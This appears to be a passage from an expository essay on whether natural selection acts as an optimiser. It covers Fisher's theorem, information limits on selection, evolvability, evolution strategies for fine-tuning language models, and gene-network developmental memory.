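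When the effects of genes simply add up, recombination has no good combinations to break, and it helps. *A mathematical analysis of the evolutionary benefits of sexual reproduction* (2015) proves that, in an infinite population with such additive effects, sexual reproduction optimises mean fitness more efficiently than asexual reproduction.

### What Fisher's theorem covers

These declines do not contradict Fisher's fundamental theorem, because it covers only part of the change in mean fitness. George Price worked out this reading in 1972, and Warren Ewens and Anthony Edwards later developed it. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, writes the total change as

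Δ*W̄* = Σ *b*<sub>*i*</sub> Δ*p*<sub>*i*</sub> + Σ *p*′<sub>*i*</sub> Δ*b*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the frequency of a gene variant, *p*′<sub>*i*</sub> its frequency in the next generation, and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> its average effect on fitness. Fisher's theorem gives the first sum, in which frequencies change while the average effects stay fixed. The second sum contains everything that alters those effects, including changes in the other genes, in the behaviour of rivals and in the climate.

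In the first generation of the game, the share of cooperators falls from 0.9 to 0.868. If each type's fitness had stayed the same, this shift would have raised mean fitness by 0.032, which is Fisher's part of the change. But both types now meet fewer cooperators, which lowers everyone's fitness by 0.096, so mean fitness falls by 0.064.

Researchers now agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether Fisher's part should be called the change due to natural selection. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, argues that it should, because it identifies the individuals whose descendants will predominate. Mean fitness does not identify them, since a population of cooperators has higher mean fitness but still evolves away from cooperation. In Gardner's view, the declines in mean fitness refute the idea that adaptation works for the good of the species.

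The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects the label in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, because selection itself often changes the average effects. The loss of 0.096 in the game, for instance, happens only because selection made defectors more common. The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested a weaker label, "selection in a constant environment", where the environment includes the other genes. Birch replies that when genes interact or fitness depends on frequency, selection cannot act without changing that environment, so the qualified claim has no content.

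Frank thinks one should understand both sides, and compares Fisher's method with gradient descent, which also works out the effect of each parameter while holding the others fixed. The comparison is fair up to a point. With a fixed loss and a small enough step, the separate effects add up to the total change, so the loss falls. In the game, though, the part left out is three times as large as Fisher's part, however small the step. Fisher's theorem therefore shows which types will spread, but not whether the population will become fitter. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) proves a version that holds even when fitness depends on frequency. In this version, variance in fitness determines how fast the shares of the types change, whether or not mean fitness improves.

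### Moving targets, drift and selfish genes

Fisher did not expect mean fitness to keep rising. As Grafen (2020) recounts in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, Fisher subtracted one term for the deterioration of the environment and another for crowding from the increase due to selection. Grafen's own model has a trait whose best value moves steadily, and a growth rate that falls by *d*²/(2τ²) when the population's mean is a distance *d* from the best value. Suppose that τ is 5, the heritable variance is 0.5 and the best value moves by 0.02 per generation. The population's mean then settles 1 unit behind the best value, which lowers its growth rate by 0.02. Each generation, selection adds 0.0008 to mean fitness and the movement of the best value removes the same amount. If the best value moved twice as fast, the lag would double and the reduction in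 growth rate would quadruple.

In small populations, drift can spread harmful mutations. By a standard approximation, a mutation that lowers fitness by 1 per cent has about a 1 in 320 chance of taking over a population of 100, compared with 1 in 100 for a mutation with no effect. In a population of 10,000, its chance is practically zero.

High mutation rates can also favour a type with lower fitness, an effect called survival of the flattest. Suppose one type has 10 offspring and mutation ruins 70 per cent of them, while another has 6 and mutation ruins 20 per cent. The second type spreads because it leaves 4.8 intact offspring, compared with 3 for the first. *Direct From Darwin* mentions experiments with digital organisms in which populations evolved this kind of robustness even though it lowered their peak fitness.

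Some genes spread even though they harm the organisms that carry them. A gene normally passes to half of its carrier's offspring. If a gene gets into 90 per cent of them, it can spread from rarity even if it cuts its carriers' fertility by up to 44 per cent, because 0.9 × 0.56 is slightly more than a half. The t haplotype, a stretch of chromosome in house mice, is a well-known example. Males with one copy pass it to most of their offspring, although two copies often kill the animal or make males sterile. *The gene’s-eye view, major transitions and the formal darwinism project* (2014) concludes more generally that organisms show adaptations only to the extent that the same outcomes benefit all their genes.

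### Is every trait an adaptation?

In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised biologists for treating each trait as the solution to some problem. They compared many traits to spandrels, the tapering spaces that appear wherever a dome rests on round arches. The mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the architect planned the building around them, but the spaces are a by-product of the arches. Gould and Lewontin complained that when one story about a trait's usefulness failed, biologists looked for another and neglected drift, the constraints of development and the side effects of selection on other traits. The beaks that grew deeper because selection favoured longer ones are an example of such a side effect, since the extra depth itself gave no advantage.

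Gardner accepts that organisms are imperfect but defends assuming perfection as a research method. Biologists work out what an optimal organism would do, compare this with what real organisms do, and treat a mismatch as a sign that the model is missing something. This method has produced many useful predictions. But as Gould and Lewontin complained, a biologist who always repairs the model after a failure can make almost any trait look optimal. The method yields evidence of optimality only when the repaired model passes a new test.

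### Individuals that act as if maximising

Paternotte (2020) separates the question of whether selection maximises something from the question of whether it produces individuals that act as if they were maximising something. The game shows why the answers can differ. Once everyone defects, mean fitness is at its minimum, but each defector is doing the best it can given what the others do, because a lone cooperator would leave no offspring instead of 1. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

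In his Formal Darwinism research programme, Grafen tries to state the second idea mathematically. He connects the Price equation with an optimisation problem, which consists of a set of possible phenotypes and a quantity to maximise. He proves that every individual has the best available phenotype exactly when there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on and no available phenotype would spread if it appeared. The proof assumes that there is no mutation, that inheritance is fair, that all individuals face the same circumstances and that nobody's fitness depends on what others do.

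A later version allows social behaviour by replacing fitness with inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on its own reproduction and its effects on the reproduction of others, with the latter weighted by relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a behaviour that leaves an animal with one fewer offspring raises its inclusive fitness if it gives a sibling more than two extra. Frequency dependence remains difficult. Grafen (1999), in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, had already conceded that in such cases there may be nothing for selection to maximise.

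Birch's main objection is that the proofs do not show where populations come to rest. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause severe anaemia. If fitness is 1 for people with one copy, 0.9 for those with none and 0.2 for those with two, the population settles when the sickle-cell variant makes up a ninth of all copies of the gene. Mean fitness is then as high as random mating allows, about 0.91, but only a fifth of people have the fittest genotype. Even if everyone had that genotype, half of their children would inherit either no copies of the variant or two.

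Mutation might eventually supply a gene that protects against malaria without causing anaemia. The biologist Peter Hammerstein has argued that such mutations remove genetic obstacles to optimality in the long run. This can happen only if the environment stays the same for long enough, which no theorem can guarantee.

Okasha argues in *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* that populations climb the adaptive landscape only under particular conditions and rarely by the steepest route, so comparing selection with goal-directed choice is misleading. Grafen has acknowledged that the proofs do not show when to expect optimal individuals. They define precisely what an optimal individual would be, but whether a species evolves towards that state depends on its genetics and history.

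### Which failures does machine learning share?

Frequency dependence has a close counterpart in self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. Each copy's score depends on the others, so every copy can follow its own gradient without any overall improvement. Suppose one player controls a number *x* and scores *xy*, while the other controls *y* and scores −*xy*. If both take gradient steps at the same time with step size η, the point (*x*, *y*) circles the origin, and its distance from the origin grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at each step. Populations can also cycle, as in games like rock-paper-scissors, where each of three types spreads at the expense of another and none takes over permanently.

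Changing environments correspond to non-stationary data, whose patterns shift during training. If the minimum of a parabola with curvature *c* moves by λ per step, gradient descent with learning rate η trails it by λ/(η*c*). The same formula gives the lag in Grafen's population, with the heritable variance as η and 1/τ² as *c*.

Drift corresponds only loosely to batch noise. Moran's result has no counterpart in ordinary training, because the whole set of weights carries over from one step to the next, but the same problem can arise in evolutionary algorithms that recombine genomes. Selfish genes have no counterpart in ordinary training either, since a weight cannot copy itself at the expense of the rest of the network.

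### When the description is accurate

"Optimisation over genomes against fitness" is an accurate description of natural selection when

- a genome's fitness does not depend on which other genomes are common;
- the environment changes slowly compared with the population's response;
- offspring inherit genomes nearly intact, or the effects of genes roughly add up;
- no gene gets into more than its fair share of offspring;
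- mutation is rare enough not to undo the gains;
- the population is large enough for selection to outweigh drift.

Even then, the population may stop at a local peak, where every small mutation lowers fitness although fitter genomes exist further away.

Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, show that in a fluctuating environment, selection over a long period favours the asexual type with the highest average logarithm of fitness. This average is 0.69 for a type that has two offspring every year, and 0.55 for a rival that alternates between one and three.

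Birch suggests that if a trait is close to optimal, something like these conditions probably held while it evolved, and biologists can look for evidence that they did. Engineers can often impose most of the conditions on an evolutionary algorithm by keeping the scoring rule fixed, copying genomes whole and retaining the best candidates from each round.

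## How fast can natural selection learn?

A population can meet all of these conditions and still improve slowly. Researchers have measured the speed of selection in bits of information per generation. They have also asked which functions a population can acquire in a reasonable time, and how many trials a search needs when there are many parameters.

### One bit per generation

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection continues until all eyes are blue. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) counts this as a gain of one bit, because selection has reduced two equally common eye colours to one.

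If only the better half of each generation reproduces, a type can at most double its share of the population. A type that starts with a share of 1/1,024 therefore needs at least ten generations to take over. Singling out one type among 1,024 equally common ones takes ten bits, so the population gains at most one bit per generation. Selection can be stronger when parents have more offspring. If each pair has *N* offspring and two of them survive, a type's share can grow by a factor of *N*/2, and the limit becomes log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/2) bits, which is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen. Worden first published this limit in 1995 and argued that it also holds for sexual species. The limit covers the whole organism, so Worden expects the brain's design to gain less than one bit per generation.

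Motoo Kimura had derived a similar limit in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), based on the reproduction that a population loses while it adapts. As a better type spreads, the population grows more slowly than it would if everyone already belonged to that type. In the simplest case, if the type starts with share *p*, these losses add up to ln(1/*p*), whether selection is strong or weak. The population gains log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, so each bit requires a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Kimura put the loss at 0.199 per generation, which is enough for 0.29 bits. At one generation a year, that comes to roughly 10^8 bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago.

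### What recombination adds

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay described a simple model in which a sexual population gains information much faster. A genome has *G* sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. In each generation the population doubles by reproduction, and then the less fit half dies.

In a population of random genomes with *G* = 10,000 sites, individuals have 5,000 good sites on average, with a standard deviation of √*G*/2, or 50. Keeping only the half with the most good sites raises the mean by √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations (Andrews and Salzberg, 2004, *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*), which is 40 good sites in this example.

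An asexual population cannot repeat this gain for long, because each cull uses up variation that only mutation can restore. MacKay found that such a population gains at most about one bit per generation. With recombination, offspring combine good sites from different parents and still vary widely, so each cull adds on the order of √*G* good sites. If no good variant is lost by chance, nearly all 10,000 sites are good after about 250 generations. The doubling argument still applies to copies of existing genomes, but recombination keeps producing new genomes.

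Worden's objection that MacKay never properly defines the information in a genome is easy to answer with Worden's own rule for eye colour. If each site affects some visible trait, the rule counts one bit for each site that starts as an even mixture and ends up uniform. By this count, the population gains 10,000 bits in 250 generations, or 40 per generation.

The objection to additive fitness is more serious. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works, so Worden argues that fitness is at least a product of many terms, not a sum. But a product alone does not restore the old limit, because culling depends only on rank, and ranking individuals by a product of positive numbers gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of their logarithms. The square-root rate could fail only when a variant that helps in one genome does harm in another.

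Andrews and Salzberg studied such a case, in which they divide the genome into pairs of sites. Each site is 0 or 1, and a pair is good if its two sites match. While 0 and 1 are equally common, recombination breaks up matching pairs as fast as selection makes them more common, much as it did with the genomes AB and ab in the earlier example. Once chance has made 0 or 1 slightly more common, selection enlarges the imbalance. But with 10,000 sites, their formulas imply that the imbalance grows by only about 1 per cent per generation at first.

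*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) considers the opposite extreme from MacKay's model, where every site affects the value of every other. A population starts from a random genome of *L* sites, each with four possible letters, and adapts one mutation at a time. It fixes only about ln(3*L* − 1) beneficial mutations before it reaches a local peak, or about 17 for 5 million sites. Every site is then under selection, so a biologist who counted two bits for each would report 10 million bits, although nearly the whole sequence is still random.

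Worden is right that MacKay's model poorly describes how a protein evolves. But many traits depend on a large number of variants with small, roughly independent effects, and for these traits a general limit of one bit per generation is too low.

### One bit for each parent

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a limit that covers both kinds of population. They define information by comparing what selection does with what would happen without it. Imagine many replays of the same population's history, some with selection and some with only mutation and drift. The information is the number of bits by which the two sets of outcomes differ, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In each generation,

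gain in information ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

where *N* is now the population size and *k* is the number of parents that selection chooses for each offspring, one or two. *C* measures how much fitness varies. It is the average of *w* log<sub>2</sub> *w* over the population, where *w* is relative fitness. When only the better half reproduces, *w* is 2 for one half and 0 for the other, so *C* is 1/2 × 2 × 1 = 1. The limit is thus one bit for each parent chosen, and a sexual population of 10,000 could in principle gain 20,000 bits per generation.

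Strong selection leaves most of this capacity unused because it repeats the same choice. Suppose that one member of a population of 100 carries a new variant. A breeder can make the variant take over at once by letting only its carrier reproduce. This outcome had a probability of 1 in 100 under drift and is now certain, so the gain is log<sub>2</sub> 100, or 6.6 bits. *C* is also 6.6, so the limit is a hundred times the gain. Under very weak selection, the gain can approach *N* bits for each unit of *C*. Hledík and colleagues think that Kimura's and Worden's limits were so much lower because their models leave out drift.

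For humans, they assume a population of 10,000, two selected parents and a *C* of 0.03. The limit is then 600 bits per generation, or 6 × 10^8 bits in a million generations, a tenth of the human genome's maximum capacity. They doubt that humans gained this much, since some selection was probably strong and some may have reversed earlier gains.

A population must also protect what it has gained, because mutation keeps damaging it. If selection on each site is strong, a population maintains about ln 2/μ bits for each unit of *C*, where μ is the mutation rate per site. If selection is weak and recombination is free, the figure rises to

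*N* / (μ(1 + 4*N*μ))

In one simulation, a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 sites maintained 88 bits at a *C* of only 0.0012. This is 71,000 bits per unit of *C*, compared with about 1,400 under strong selection. Each site held about 0.09 bits, which means it had the good variant roughly 67 per cent of the time instead of 50. Without recombination, a population can maintain only of the order of ln(*N*)/μ bits, however strong selection is.

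The essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* argued for a limit of a few bits per generation, but its addendum reports that the limit did not hold in a simulated sexual population. The amount of information that the population could support grew as 1/μ². *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains that if genomes contain *M* harmful mutations on average and mating is random, removing the worse half of the population lowers that average by about √*M*. A population can therefore withstand about √*M* new mutations per genome in each generation, and halving the mutation rate allows about four times as many sites. The formula from Hledík and colleagues gives the same scaling, becoming 1/(4μ²) when *N*μ is large.

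### Which functions can evolve?

A rate in bits does not show whether selection can find a particular solution. The survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) outlines a definition of what is evolvable that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 2009. An organism faces *n* conditions, each true or false, and responds with +1 or −1. Each combination of conditions has an ideal response. The organism's performance is the average product of its response and the ideal one, so it is 1 for an organism that is always right and 0 for one that does no better than guessing.

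In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and each variant meets a limited number of situations. If some variants do better than the parent by a set margin, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a variant that does about equally well replaces the parent. A class of functions is evolvable if some scheme of mutation brings the population close to any ideal function in the class within a reasonable time. This means that the numbers of generations, variants and situations grow no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, and of the accuracy required, which rules out exponential growth like 2^*n*.

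The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that this is equivalent to a known form of learning, which uses correlational queries. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states both halves of the proof. The learner proposes a function and receives the approximate correlation between that function and the target, without ever seeing an individual example. It can imitate evolution by asking for the performance of each variant. Conversely, Feldman showed that for any efficient learner of this kind, one can design mutations that let selection imitate it.

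*Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (Yu and Zhou, 2009) summarises earlier results, including that conjunctions, which respond with +1 only when every condition on a list is true, are evolvable if the organism always meets situations from the same known distribution. Suppose the ideal response is +1 only when conditions 1 and 2 are both true, and each condition is true half the time. An organism that responds only to condition 3 has a performance of 0. A mutant that responds to condition 1 instead scores 0.5, and a further mutant that requires both conditions 1 and 2 scores 1. Selection can favour each of these mutations because each raises performance.

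Parity functions offer no such steps. Here the ideal response is +1 when an odd number of the conditions on a hidden list are true. An organism with any wrong list is right exactly half the time, even if its list differs from the hidden one by a single condition. With 100 conditions, there are 2^100 possible lists. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) reports that no efficient algorithm can learn parity from statistical queries, which include correlational ones, so parity is not evolvable. A learner that sees individual examples without errors can learn parity, because each example gives an equation about the hidden list, and slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough to solve for it. Selection can't use the separate examples because it acts only on how well an organism does overall.

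The definition makes evolution easier in some ways than it is in nature. The ideal function never changes, and a theorist can choose mutations that suit the class, even though nature may not supply them. A polynomial number of generations can also be far more than any species has had. A proof that a class is not evolvable is therefore more informative about nature than a proof that it is.

### Genes and multiplicative weights

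Valiant's definition does not include recombination. In 2014 Erick Chastain, Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou and Umesh Vazirani connected recombination with the multiplicative-weights algorithm, a method for making repeated choices among *m* options. The algorithm gives each option a weight and chooses in proportion to the weights. After every round it multiplies each weight by 1 + ε × payoff, where ε is a small number.

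Chastain and colleagues showed that the frequencies of a gene's variants follow this rule when selection is weak and recombination keeps different genes nearly independent. Each gene corresponds to a separate decision-maker, and its variants are the options. A variant's payoff depends on the average fitness of the genomes that contain it, and ε is the strength of selection. For example, if two variants are equally common and their carriers have average fitnesses of 1.02 and 1, the fitter variant's share rises from 50 to about 50.5 per cent.

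The comparison brings a guarantee about speed. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the average payoff over *T* rounds falls short of the best single option's by at most about

ε + ln(*m*) / (ε*T*)

With two variants, an ε of 0.01 and 10,000 generations, the shortfall is at most 0.017. The number of variants affects this bound only through its logarithm, so a gene with many variants is not much slower than a gene with two. But the guarantee only compares each gene's performance with how its best variant would have done alongside the partners that were actually present. It does not compare the whole genome with the best possible combination, so a population can satisfy it while at a low local fitness peak.

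### The cost of many dimensions

The usual argument against evolving a modern neural network, which has billions of parameters, is that a random change has almost no chance of pointing in a useful direction. The earlier derivations showed that mutations follow the gradient only on average. A random step of length 1 in *n* dimensions typically has a component of about 1/√*n* along the gradient, which is 0.000012 for 7 billion parameters.

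Evolution strategies reduce the noise by averaging over a population. They add random noise *v*<sub>*i*</sub> of size σ to the current parameters to make each of *N* candidates, measure the candidates' scores *R*<sub>*i*</sub>, and then update:

new parameters = old parameters + α × (1/*N*) Σ *R*<sub>*i*</sub> *v*<sub>*i*</sub>

where α is a learning rate and the scores are usually rescaled to have a mean of zero. Suppose that the landscape curves equally in every direction and the perturbations are small. With the best choice of α, such a step achieves about *N*/(*N* + *n*) of the improvement that a step along the true gradient would. For a population of 30 and 7 billion parameters, this is one part in 230 million. The number of trials needed for a given improvement therefore grows in proportion to *n*. A theoretical analysis by Vemula and colleagues in 2019 was even more pessimistic, with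 a cost that grows as the square of the number of parameters.

The calculation changes if the score depends on only a few directions. Suppose the score curves equally along 200 combinations of the parameters and is flat along all the others. Random movement in the flat directions then does not lower the score, and a population of 30 achieves 30/230, or 13 per cent, of the gradient's improvement. This fraction depends on how many directions affect the score, and only experiments can show how many do in a real network.

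### Evolution strategies on language models

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Engineers first pretrain it to predict a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it for particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a program scores them, and backpropagation makes the tokens in the better answers more likely. Standard algorithms such as PPO and GRPO explore by choosing different tokens, whereas evolution strategies change the model's weights.

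Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the weights of models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using a population of only 30. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. All methods used the same total number of training evaluations. The percentage of correct answers for five of the seven models was as follows.

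| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO, 30 answers per question | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Across all seven models, evolution strategies gained 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO. In most cases they matched reinforcement learning's final performance with less than a fifth of the evaluations. Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings of PPO and GRPO separately for each model but used one set for all the evolutionary runs, so the comparison probably isn't biased in evolution's favour, though it is based mainly on one narrow task.

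They also rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for short answers. When the penalty for departing from the original model was weak or absent, GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies never did this in the reported runs, even though they had no such penalty. The best evolution strategies setting reached about the same reward as the best GRPO setting (0.919 against 0.911) and changed the model's behaviour about half as much.

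Larger populations raise a practical problem, because each candidate normally needs its own copy of the weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called EGGROLL that avoids this. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an ordinary perturbation consists of nearly 17 million random numbers. EGGROLL can build one from two lists of 4,096 numbers, by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. The candidates can then share most of the computation, which makes training billion-parameter models with large populations about a hundred times faster. Each perturbation has a very restricted form, but the update adds many of them together, so it can still change the matrix in any direction.

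On Countdown, EGGROLL trained RWKV-7, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to 35 per cent accuracy, while GRPO reached 23 per cent in the same time on the same single processor. EGGROLL tested 1,024 answers in parallel to GRPO's 64, because backpropagation needs more memory. EGGROLL also did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 8,192 parallel answers to GRPO's 256. A 14-billion-parameter version of the model improved from 13 to 30 per cent on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The advantage depends partly on the model. RWKV processes text with a fixed amount of memory, which leaves room for a large population. EGGROLL performed only about as well as GRPO on Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design.

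Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch, with weights stored as 8-bit integers. In this experiment, a population of two did much worse than larger populations on the same data. The largest, with 1,048,576 members, reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, better than the 3.58 of a transformer of similar size trained by backpropagation, but it used about 180 times as many processor-hours.

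### Why are small populations enough?

Qiu and colleagues offer several explanations but have not yet tested them directly. One is that reinforcement learning adds randomness at every token, so it is hard to tell which of hundreds of choices led to the reward. An evolution strategy perturbs the weights once, then has the model write the whole answer by always picking its most likely token, which makes the score less noisy. They also suggest that averaging over perturbed models smooths a jagged landscape, in which a tiny change to the weights can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Both ideas could explain an advantage over reinforcement learning, but neither removes the problem of dimension.

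Their other suggestion does address it. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a language model has a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that a search restricted to a few directions can achieve most of the improvement. Counting bits supports the same conclusion. The experiment with short answers used 30 scores in each of 1,000 updates. Even at 32 bits per score, that is less than a million bits, far too few to set 7 billion weights separately, so most of what the fine-tuned model can do must already have been in the pretrained weights. The same is true of reinforcement learning when each answer receives only a single score.

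Sarkar and colleagues prove in the EGGROLL paper that, under certain smoothness conditions, the average update approaches the true gradient if the noise on each of *d* parameters shrinks faster than 1/√*d*. If the noise shrinks more slowly, the average update can grow without limit on some smooth landscapes. The theorem describes an average over all possible perturbations, so it doesn't establish how many of them a search must try.

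In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) do analyse finite populations. They find that, on a landscape that is locally a straight slope, EGGROLL's simplest perturbations add very little to the sampling noise of an ordinary evolution strategy (only 0.098 per cent for matrices of width 4,096). The ordinary noise remains, and it is the source of the problem of dimension. They also replace EGGROLL's two tests of each direction, one forwards and one backwards, with a single test. In fourteen fine-tuning settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters, this change gave better results than EGGROLL in the same time in eleven, and significantly worse results in none.

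The worst case is therefore a poor guide to fine-tuning, where the useful directions seem to be few and a population of 30 can find them. Small populations did badly when training from scratch, where the search lacks the advantage of starting from a pretrained model.

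## Can natural selection generalise to environments it has not met?

Past evolution may have organised living things so that random mutations are more often useful, just as pretraining seems to make useful changes to a language model easier to find. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) point out in *Facilitated Variation* that many different mutations can reshape the beak of Darwin's finches by changing the amount of a single signalling molecule. Similarly, a longer limb does not need separate mutations for bone, muscle, blood vessels and nerves, because they all respond to the same growth signals.

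Biologists call the capacity to produce useful heritable variation evolvability. *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (Kounios, Clune and colleagues, 2016) describes a puzzle about how selection could improve it. Selection can favour a structure only for benefits the structure has already produced, and there seems to be no reason why such a structure should help with anything new.

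### Development as a learned model

Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, suggest that learning theory can resolve the puzzle. A trained network has no foresight either, but it can produce correct outputs for new inputs that share the regularities of its training examples. In evolution, the counterpart of the trained network is development, the process that builds a phenotype from a genome. Selection alters development, and development determines which phenotypes later mutations can produce.

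Suppose an animal's front and hind legs must match, while the best length changes from time to time. If separate genes control the two pairs, a mutation in one makes the legs unequal, but if a regulatory link makes both pairs grow together, a single mutation can lengthen all four. Selection favours the link because it helps whenever longer or shorter legs are an advantage, and it will also help with a length that no ancestor had. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) cites a mathematical analysis of this two-trait case, in which positive links evolve when selection pushes the traits in the same direction and negative links evolve when it pushes them in opposite directions.

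### How a gene network stores past targets

Watson, Wagner and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"*, extended this idea to whole networks of genes. In their model, each gene has an activity level, which can be positive or negative and which determines one trait. The genome has two parts. One is a list of the embryo's starting levels. The other is a table *B* of regulatory links, in which *b*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the effect of gene *j* on gene *i*. Development repeats the step

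*P*(*t* + 1) = *P*(*t*) + tanh(*B* *P*(*t*)) − 0.2 *P*(*t*)

where *P* is the list of activity levels. The function tanh squeezes each gene's total input into the range from −1 to 1, and the last term is decay. Fitness is higher the better the adult's levels agree with a target pattern of pluses and minuses. In a version with eight traits, the target alternated between two patterns every 2,000 generations, for 800,000 generations in all.

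Let *s*<sub>*i*</sub>, either +1 or −1, be the target sign of trait *i*, and suppose the organism already has the right signs. A small increase in the link *b*<sub>*ij*</sub> pushes gene *i* towards gene *j*'s sign. This raises fitness if *s*<sub>*i*</sub> and *s*<sub>*j*</sub> are the same and lowers it if they differ, so selection changes the link in the direction of *s*<sub>*i*</sub> × *s*<sub>*j*</sub>. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a similar rule for the brain, often summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together".

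Suppose there are four traits and the two targets are + + − − and + − + −. Traits 1 and 4 have opposite signs in both targets, and so do traits 2 and 3. Each of the other four pairs agrees in one target and disagrees in the other, so the changes to its links cancel. This leaves the network with two rules, that traits 1 and 4 are opposite and that traits 2 and 3 are opposite. Only four patterns obey both rules: the two targets and their mirror images, − − + + and − + − +. A genome with a separate gene for each trait and no links could store only the average of the targets, which is zero for traits 2 and 3.

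Development then brings the gene levels into line with the rules. If genes 1 and 4 inhibit each other with a strength of 1 and start at 0.3 and 0.1, their levels after one step are 0.14 and −0.21, and they end up close to 5 and −5.

The student project *Reimplementation of "The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and Developmental Memory"* reproduced the paper's main results. The evolved links resembled those Hebb's rule produces, and random embryos developed into past targets. In a larger version with 1,764 traits, the targets were portraits of Charles Darwin and Hebb, and an embryo containing a fragment of one portrait developed into the whole portrait.

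*Phenotypes to remember* (Szilágyi, Szabó and colleagues, 2020) tested a more realistic model, with a population of 100 individuals and gene activity that could not be negative. Each of three embryonic states had to develop into its own adult state. Selection still found networks that worked, but they followed Hebb's rule only partly. For example, most genes evolved to inhibit themselves, whereas Hebb's rule makes a gene's effect on itself positive. In networks that the group constructed by formula, every additional 100 genes allowed about two to six more developmental pathways.

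### Generalising from some environments to others

To find out whether evolution can prepare a population for new targets as well as recall past ones, Parter, Kashtan and Alon evolved simulated logic circuits with four inputs, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. One goal was to return "true" if exactly one of *x* and *y* was true, or exactly one of *w* and *z* was. Every 20 generations, the goal for one of the pairs changed from "exactly one is true" to "both are equal", or the reverse. The circuits evolved a separate module for each pair and could then adapt to a familiar goal with one or two mutations. Circuits that had evolved under a single fixed goal needed about five times as many mutations when the goal changed.

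The modules also helped with some new goals. Parter and colleagues mixed equal numbers of circuits from the two histories and gave them a goal that required one module to compute an unfamiliar function. Descendants of the circuits that had evolved under changing goals took over in about 70 per cent of runs. Neither group had an advantage when the new goal was a random function. Simulated RNA molecules that had evolved under changing goals adapted faster to new combinations of familiar parts, but not to unfamiliar parts.

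*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) uses the gene-network model to study when such generalisation fails. Its imaginary insects have four body parts, such as a pair of wings or a tail, and each part consists of four traits. Only two of the 16 possible states of each part are ever useful. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 useful insects, which form eight pairs of mirror images. Counting one insect from each pair, the class has eight patterns, and the researchers used only three of them as targets during evolution.

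The simulation represented the population as a single genome and kept a mutation only if it raised fitness under the current target. Links mutated less often than the embryo's starting levels and by much smaller amounts, so development changed slowly. Afterwards, the researchers kept the links fixed, developed 5,000 random embryos and counted how often each adult pattern appeared. A network that had learned the whole class would produce all eight of its patterns equally often.

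The results depended on *K*, the number of generations between changes of target. A small *K* corresponds to a low learning rate, because the population adapts only slightly to each target before the next one arrives.

| Time between changes (*K*) | Patterns that development produced |
|---|---|
| 2 generations | One compromise, which was none of the three targets |
| 40,000 generations | All three targets, and three unseen patterns less often |
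| 2 million generations | The first two targets |
| 4 million generations | The first target only |

When the target changed every two generations, each body part took the state most common among the three targets. With very long intervals, the links became so strong under the early targets that later targets could not change them. A wide range of intermediate intervals worked better, but none produced the whole class. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* also reports that intermediate rates work best, although in its experiments the best rate was one change about every 30 generations. The best interval presumably depends on how fast mutations can alter development.

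### Overfitting and the cost of links

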